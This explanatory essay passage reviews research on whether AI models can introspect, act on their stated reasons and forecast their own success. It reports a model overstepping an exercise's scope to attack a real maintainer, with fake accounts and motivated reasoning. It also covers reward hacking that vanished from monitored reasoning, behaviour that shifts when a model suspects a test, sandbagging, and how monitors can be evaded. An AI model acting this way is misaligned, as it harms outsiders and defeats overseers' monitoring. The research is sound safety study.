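The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate how heavily the models actually weighted each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. The models couldn't work out the answers from their own choices, because they didn't see those choices in the same conversation. They also couldn't rely on common sense about what buyers like, because the weights were random.

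| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before the models learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After they learned the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74. Training on reports also made them more accurate for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

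These are good results, but they don't show that the models inspected how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences accurately without such inspection. Outsiders could also learn the preference weights, as the researchers did by watching the models choose.

### Detecting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) tried to test inspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by some word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represents the word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that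 a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, added one of these patterns to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Its reports were therefore believable, but it missed or mishandled most injections, so the lack of a report was only weak evidence that there had been no injection.

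Injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. But when Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining injections, just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, did best overall. Newer models may do better, although success didn't rise strongly with capability among the other models.

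In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and later asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So the model seems to use its earlier activations, and not only the text, to judge whether an output was its own.

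### An alarm that doesn't identify the fault

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent responses, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layers and Llama detected 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. However, Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of cases and Llama in at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

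Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so it can answer correctly without any insight. They also found that models sometimes report an injection because they tend to say yes to this style of question. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still think part of the effect is real.

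*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models in Lindsey's experiment detect the injections themselves. Only the injected trials in that experiment are unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, frequently reported these prompts as injections. Neither could reliably tell the prompts from injections, even when given a separate answer for prompt tampering. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, which outsiders can't modify, so those models might still pass.

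In some experiments, models predict labels calculated from their own activations. A re-examination of these experiments found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success didn't require access to the activations.

Noticing a problem is most useful if the agent can then correct it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could deliberately change their activations. A model had to repeat one sentence 50 times and try to raise a score, without knowing that the score came from its activations. The sentence was fixed, so the model couldn't raise the score by rewording it. None of the four models showed reliable control over its activations. In one set of trials, activations linked to positive sentiment drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random.

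### Stored self-descriptions and monitoring

Singh and colleagues separate two requirements for a strong claim of introspection. The model's report about itself must depend on internal information that the input doesn't reveal, and it must come from a representation of the model's own processing. Self-simulation can meet the first requirement without the second, because the model only has to produce its response and report a property of it. A stored description of the model's preferences doesn't meet the second either, since the model can recall it without monitoring any decision.

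Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show how much a model's self-reports can differ from its behaviour. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on choices like Macbeth's. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was supposed to learn, but its self-reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained on self-reports. Smaller models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their self-reports correlated negatively with their choices.

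They then looked for the cause inside the larger model. They call a report "faithful" if it is accurate, and "grounded" if it arises from the process it describes. A report could be accurate without being grounded, for instance if the model had learned a true sentence about itself separately from the behaviour. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the model, each with one accurate and one inaccurate add-on, and measured how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the patterns for choosing and reporting averaged 0.34 for the accurate add-ons and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The accurate add-ons therefore seem to draw more on the same stored preferences for both tasks.

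The two groups overlap, so this measure can't certify a single model. It also doesn't show monitoring, because the model made its choices and its reports in separate conversations. A shared preference can explain why a description fits the model's decisions in general, but it doesn't show whether something unusual affected a particular decision.

Suppose an agent says it always runs the tests before submitting a patch. It ran them in 97 of 100 familiar repairs, but in only 4 of 20 repairs on a new service, where the tests take an hour. Its claim is right for 84% of all 120 repairs but only 20% of those on the new service. An engineer who checked the claim only against familiar repairs would trust it on the new service too, where it is usually wrong.

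| Basis for "I will run the tests" | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A stored description of its habits | The habits have changed, or never covered this kind of task. |
| The same preference that guides its choices | Something else decides the matter, such as a deadline. |
| Simulating its response to the situation | The task is too long to simulate, or the situation turns out differently. |
| Monitoring the work in progress | The internal signal is too weak, or the problem hasn't arisen yet. |

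Even perfect monitoring would therefore not be enough to forecast success accurately, because success also depends on the task and on future events.

### What would settle the disagreement

Experiments up to late 2026 indicate that some models can describe preferences they learned in training, and that training on accurate reports makes them better at it. Some models can also detect a disturbance in their processing, though unreliably. None of these experiments shows a model dependably monitoring its own work on an ordinary task.

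Researchers disagree about whether detecting a disturbance is introspection. Lindsey counts it as a limited, functional kind, but acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. Lederman and Mahowald also count it as introspection, and compare it to an influential theory of human introspection, which holds that people notice something unusual in their own thinking and then make up an explanation. Singh and colleagues think a general sensitivity to anything odd could explain the detection.

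Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set a much higher standard. They think a system can improve itself without limit only if it can recover and simulate an adequate description of itself. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current models. But an agent could fall far short of their standard and still give the engineer a useful warning.

Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal signal that meets three conditions. It should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, researchers should be able to separate it from side effects of the disturbance, and the model should use it to adjust its confidence or behaviour. In the coding agent, this might be a signal that rises whenever the agent loses track of the code, whatever the cause, and makes the agent stop and check.

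## When stated reasons and actual conduct come apart

The coding agent can correctly tell the engineer that nobody should edit a login service before reproducing the fault, and may then edit the service without reproducing it. The advice is still good, and the agent needed no special knowledge of itself to give it, because it concerns software in general. But the engineer will probably expect the agent to follow it.

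Experiments with button-pressing games, rhyme schemes and simulated cyberattacks show that a good explanation of a procedure is a much less reliable sign of the ability to carry it out in language models than in people. It is reasonable to expect a colleague who explains a procedure well to be able to follow it, because people usually can.

### Working out the best option and not taking it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had models play a game with several buttons and 50 presses. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The player has to divide the presses between the button that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. A standard method, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common version,

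score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number for this button. After 20 presses, a button that has paid an average of 0.6 over 15 presses scores 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23. One that has paid 0.3 over 5 presses scores 0.3 + 1.09 = 1.39, so the less familiar button comes first. An untried button has an unlimited bonus and beats both.

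The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and press a button accordingly. Over 64 games, 87% of its calculations identified the right button. Even when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). The researchers call this mismatch the knowing-doing gap, a term from earlier studies.

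By these definitions, the greedy choice differs from the best one only when the model has never pressed the best button. So in most cases the model had worked out that it should try a new button, but then pressed a familiar one. A coding agent would be doing the same if it concluded that the fault was probably in a module it hadn't opened, then went back to editing the file it had open.

The model could generally use numbers reasonably well. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it nearly matched UCB. Training can also narrow the gap. Smaller Gemma2 models tried more of the buttons after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share they tried from 50% to 70%. All these models are small by late-2026 standards. Schmied and colleagues expected larger ones to behave similarly but didn't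 test any.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Examiners ask for definitions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus. A correct definition therefore rules out most of the mistakes a person might make.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can't infer understanding from correct answers, as we do with people, if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but misapplies the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o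 correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

To measure how often models can define a concept but not use it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when writing an example and 40% when editing one. When they had to say whether an example was genuine, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is guessing, which means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. Results varied by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

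One objection is that a single definition is too easy a test, for people as well as models. In response, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystones that also required several correct classifications, but these improved the prediction only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. That standard is strict, since a model that gets 90% of such questions right would get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time. Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers answer with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than giving people the same tasks.

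Another test measured whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted what it had set out to produce in about 32% of cases, compared with only 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and apply a concept wrongly.

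These failures come from a lack of ability, as when a model breaks a rhyme scheme because it can't rhyme. The problem is more serious when a model correctly states a rule it is able to follow, then breaks it.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

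Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. In long tasks, the software around a model regularly replaces the history of its work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

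On average, it took about four additions for Mythos 5 to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample.

An explicit order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), down from all of them. That is still a high failure rate for a direct prohibition, and with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would often come in the developer's or user's instructions rather than in a summary, but the drop shows that text in the summary could change what the model did. For an engineer, this suggests writing "do not touch the billing service" into the agent's instructions, instead of mentioning that real customers depend on it and leaving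 the agent to infer the rule.

Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed the gap clearly: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

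None of these questions was about what the model was going to do, so a model that calls an attack harmful and then attacks hasn't made a false prediction. Researchers could use the same set-up to test self-prediction by adding a third branch, asking the model there to forecast its next 50 turns, and comparing the forecast with what happened in the first branch. Binder and colleagues' self-prediction experiments, described earlier, made this kind of comparison only for answers a few words long.

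### Reasons that suit the plan

The models write private reasoning before acting. Depending on the model, this reasoning included explicit thought about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the attacking runs.

When the models did discuss the maintainer, they often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In one, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the conclusion the model needs in order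 to continue influences how it treats the evidence.

They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises, each with an out-of-scope target the model might attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
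| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave obstacles as its reason for holding back, and it did attack in the replay of the original incident. Its stated reasons are useful here because they indicate that a clean record may not last once the obstacles are gone. A reason that reflects badly on a model probably deserves more weight than a reassuring one, since the invalid arguments in the replay all supported carrying on.

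### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

An engineer could read the agent's reasoning while it works, instead of asking it questions. This helps only if the reasoning mentions what she is looking for, and training can change whether it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests.

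Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not lead to a production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

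If the number of hacks also increased by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

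Reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, because even at the end it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. But a reader who sees all of the reasoning can still be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident at Anthropic, where one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model had justified it with invalid reasoning.

### Why the gap exists, and how to find out

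A direct question about scope looks like an ordinary conversation, where training has taught the model to answer carefully, while a long, difficult exercise looks more like the part of training that rewards finished tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training, meant to make it respect limits, carried over less well to the exercise than to the question. They had no details of that training, so they couldn't check.

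Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how such a split could arise. Suppose that a model earns a reward *R* for completing a task and pays a penalty *F* whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule. If it succeeds with probability *p* within the rules and *q* by breaking them, and the monitor catches a fraction *d* of violations, then breaking the rules pays when

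(*q* − *p*) *R* > *d F*

If a model gets a reward of 1 for success and its chance of success is 40% within the rules and 70% outside them, breaking the rules raises its expected reward by 0.3. With a penalty of 2 for being caught, a monitor that catches one violation in ten lowers the expected reward by only 0.2, so training favours the violation. The monitor would have to catch more than 15% of violations to reverse this, and Baum warns that further training can make the model better at evading it. A model that can tell alignment training from task training may then learn to respect the rules only in alignment training. Baum argues that rewards can favour motivated reasoning in a similar way, even if nobody grades the reasoning. This analysis of incentives shows that training could cause the split between stated reasons and conduct, but not that it did in Mythos 5.

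Researchers could test this explanation by asking the question during the task, just before the attack, and letting the model continue with its answer in context. In the replay, the answer stayed in a separate branch and never became part of the model's work. If the model stopped after answering during the task, the judgement had been available but unused. If its answer was again that the attack would harm someone and it went ahead anyway, the judgement was present but had less influence on its actions than the goal of finishing the task.

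A model's answers may also differ from its conduct because it suspects a test. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may see no harm in attacking them, while one may behave well because it thinks someone is testing its ethics. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the 100-exercise runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it mentioned such a test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion and led to a more careful answer. Newer Claude models attack less but also suspect a test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In the larger evaluation, it stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

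Researchers could measure the effect of suspicion by varying how realistic the exercise looks while keeping the task the same. They can't rely only on what a model writes about its suspicions, because it may write "this is only a simulation" to excuse an attack it was going to make anyway. This may have happened with Mythos 5, which said more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence hadn't become any stronger. A measure based on the model's internal activations might be harder to bias, if researchers could show that it tracks what the model treats as real.

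A model's written reasoning may also not produce its action. Schmied and colleagues trained two versions of a model to copy UCB's choices in the button game, one with written reasoning and one without, and both did about as well as UCB. Good choices in that experiment didn't depend on the reasoning. But in their reinforcement learning experiments, a model trained without reasoning barely matched an untrained one that reasoned first, so reasoning sometimes does affect what a model does.

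Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning determines its conduct in a particular case by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the act changes too. In the button game, they could alter the scores the model has just calculated so that a different button comes first. If its choices follow the altered scores, they depend on the calculation, and if it keeps pressing the familiar button, they don't. For the attacks, researchers could replace "the maintainer is presumably simulated" with "the maintainer is a real person" in the middle of the model's reasoning. The 16 additions to the summary were similar to this test and didn't stop Mythos 5, but they left it free to reason its way back to the conclusion it needed to continue.

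## Forecasting success before and during a task

An engineer who can't rely on an agent's account of its reasons can still compare its predictions with what happens. The agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts and update the estimate after every command.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied a simpler case, using trivia, arithmetic and short programs. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, from a question alone, the probability of answering it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". Its true value is the share of correct answers when the model answers the question repeatedly.

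Models that had learned to predict their own success only on trivia questions could also predict it to some extent in mathematics, coding and story completion, but their probabilities there were poorly calibrated. The estimates rose, as they should, when the models received a document about the question or a hint towards the solution.

A model could predict its own successes well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the differences were small, so much of the skill was probably judging difficulty.

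### A dollar for success, a dollar for failure

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt. The models attempted the tasks separately from making these estimates. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success would have very serious consequences. Some of the models can reason privately before they answer, and the researchers switched this off so that a model couldn't solve the task first and then base its estimate on the solution.

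Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above those they couldn't. More capable models weren't reliably less overconfident or better at ranking, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability increased and ranking tended to improve. Most Claude models still ranked the tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models.

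The second experiment tested whether models act on their forecasts and whether those forecasts improve with experience. A model plays a contractor who receives nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task. For each offer, it states its chance of success, then accepts or declines. An accepted job earns $1 if the code is correct and costs $1 if it isn't. The model can see all its earlier offers, but it learns the result only for the jobs it accepted.

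The jobs came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, arranged in all 512 possible patterns of nine solvable and unsolvable jobs. Accepting every job or declining every job therefore earns nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. This design leaves out tasks that only some of the models could solve, which probably made the choices easier than they would be in practice.

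GPT-4.1 hardly learned from its failures. Its forecasts stayed far too high, and it roughly broke even. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers. It got no better at telling which jobs it could do, but its profits rose because it applied a stricter cut-off to much the same ranking. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth job, again mostly by declining more offers. Every model remained overconfident, with an average forecast above 50% even on the ninth offer.

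Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. A rational contractor has a cut-off, which may depend on its profits so far, and accepts a job only if its chance of success is higher. Nearly all the models' decisions fitted such a cut-off. Let u(w) be the value that a model places on having made w dollars. At the cut-off p, taking the job is worth exactly as much as leaving it:

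p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model that has made no money yet accepts a job only if its forecast is above 70%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.7 + 0.3 · u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. This model weighs losing a dollar 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this way, which explains why a modest drop in their forecasts led some to decline many more jobs.

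Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the forecasts caused the poor results. The evidence for rationality is a little weaker than it looks. They cite as evidence that the calculated values always rise with wealth, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 100%. Each model also wrote its forecast just before its decision, in the same reply, so the decision may match the forecast partly because the model had just written it. Still, the stated forecasts predicted the decisions well, so more accurate forecasts would probably lead to better decisions.

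Overconfidence may also make one kind of deception easier to detect. A model that hides its ability by aiming for a particular score on a test has to predict which questions it can answer. Suppose it predicts that it can solve 90% of the questions but can solve only 60%. If it aims for 45% by deliberately failing half the questions, it will score 30%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

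### Forecasts that rise during the work

For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls (running a command, for example) per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. This time the researchers could include reasoning models, because a model can't finish these tasks in its private reasoning.

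Most models' forecasts didn't improve as the models got to know each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) ranked the tasks significantly better when judging their finished work than after the first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

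The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, but later became worse at it than when they started. Early on, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. On tasks they would fail, it rose more slowly but kept rising, which eventually made the two groups harder to tell apart. So if the agent's forecast for the login service climbs from 70% to 85% late in the repair, the rise may reflect only how long the agent has been working.

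*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a larger gap in other long tasks. Halfway through, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The calibration error was 0.46, almost exactly the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so forecasts must have been too high at practically every level of confidence. Early confidence was also a weak guide to which attempts would fail. Confidence at the last step was better calibrated but still much too high.

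### Newer models and harder tasks

Forecasts from more recent models are still too high. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing code. The models were GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone, before acting. The table gives approximate averages for the 100 tasks of TBLite and the 89 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

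| Model | TBLite: forecast | TBLite: success | Gap | Terminal-Bench: forecast | Terminal-Bench: success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 | 63% | 22% | 41 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three models because it solved far more tasks, even though its forecasts were the highest. On TBLite, the models' average forecasts were within 9 points of each other, while their success rates differed by up to 31 points. On one task, which involved authentication tokens as the login service does, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

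On TBLite, GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. Forecasting GLM-5.2's average success rate of 73% for every task would have scored 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. GLM-5.2's forecasts were therefore slightly less accurate than a constant forecast, though they might still be useful for ranking tasks.

The best systems on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard complete 87.4% of its tasks, so even if they predicted certain success every time, their average forecast would be only 12.6 percentage points too high. A small gap between forecast and actual success rate on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that such systems can predict their own failures. To measure that ability, researchers would have to test them on tasks they often fail.

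More reasoning doesn't seem to improve agents' forecasts much. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their scores on long, specialised tasks. They were overconfident on average, and the amount of reasoning made virtually no difference. The small model was more overconfident than the medium and large ones, which were about equal.

A model's rating of its own skill at a whole category of work can also be unreliable. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of tasks that involved predicting outcomes from tables of data, and asked them to rate their own skill at each. These ratings were a worse guide to performance than the pattern of the models' actual predictions, which could be examined without knowing the right answers. Past performance was also a limited guide.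 For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between different questions about the same dataset, so doing well on one question was little assurance of doing well on the next.

### How people compare

People are often overconfident too. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 164 people, ChatGPT and Gemini guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. After a short practice round, they predicted how many they would get right, and after the task they estimated how many they had got right. Each chatbot did this 30 times.

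| | Average prediction before | Average estimate after | Average number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |

Before the task, ChatGPT predicted its score more accurately than people predicted theirs, with an average error of 1.5 sketches against 3.0. After the game, people's error fell to 2.4, while ChatGPT's rose to 3.7. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but then estimated that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can judge their performance by how hard the guessing felt, and that the chatbots have no such experience to use.

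Their two trivia studies, which used newer models, show that it isn't a general rule that people learn from doing a task and models don't. In one, both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately after the task than before, but people didn't. People thought they had answered 9.7 of 22 questions correctly, although each question had two possible answers and guessing would give 11 on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident both before and after the task. In the other study, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all became less accurate after the task.

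These tasks were short, and Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts to compare with their models'. It is still unknown whether a programmer would predict success at a long repair more accurately than an agent.

### Why confidence in each step misleads

An agent can be perfectly calibrated on each step of a task and still be badly overconfident about the whole task. Suppose the repair takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right. The repair's chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent used its 99% confidence in the next step as its forecast for the whole repair, it would be overconfident by about 62 percentage points.

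That calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that half the agent's tasks are easy and every step in them succeeds, while each step in the other half has a 98% chance of success. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time. But the easy tasks always succeed and the hard ones succeed 13% of the time, so the agent succeeds at 57% of its tasks overall. If every task had 50 steps of each kind, the success rate would be 36%, almost the same as if every step had a 99% chance of success. So the average confidence per step isn't enough to forecast success. The agent also needs to know whether the risky steps are spread evenly or concentrated in certain tasks, and which kind of task it has.

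Agents can also correct mistakes. If the agent in the original example noticed and repaired half of its errors, its chance of success would rise from 37% to about 61%. It can also be unclear what counts as an error. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a long task usually has many valid routes, so several actions may be right at the same step. The paper therefore defines an agent's confidence as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, which anyone can compare with the outcome.

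### A half-life for agents

A forecast for a long task could instead start from the agent's record on tasks of various lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for doing this. The rule assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work. The minutes are those a human would need for the task. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length h, its success rate on tasks of length t is

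success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

This has the same form as the law of radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord fitted the rule to data from the evaluation group METR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that take people 59 minutes. The rule predicts that it would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data. The rule predicts a 99% success rate only for tasks of about 50 seconds or less.

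The fit was not perfect. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's report on the data, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length for 50%. A constant hazard implies a factor of about three. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate after seeing a new analysis of the data. It used a more flexible curve,

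success rate = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where s sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard changes. At k = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6.

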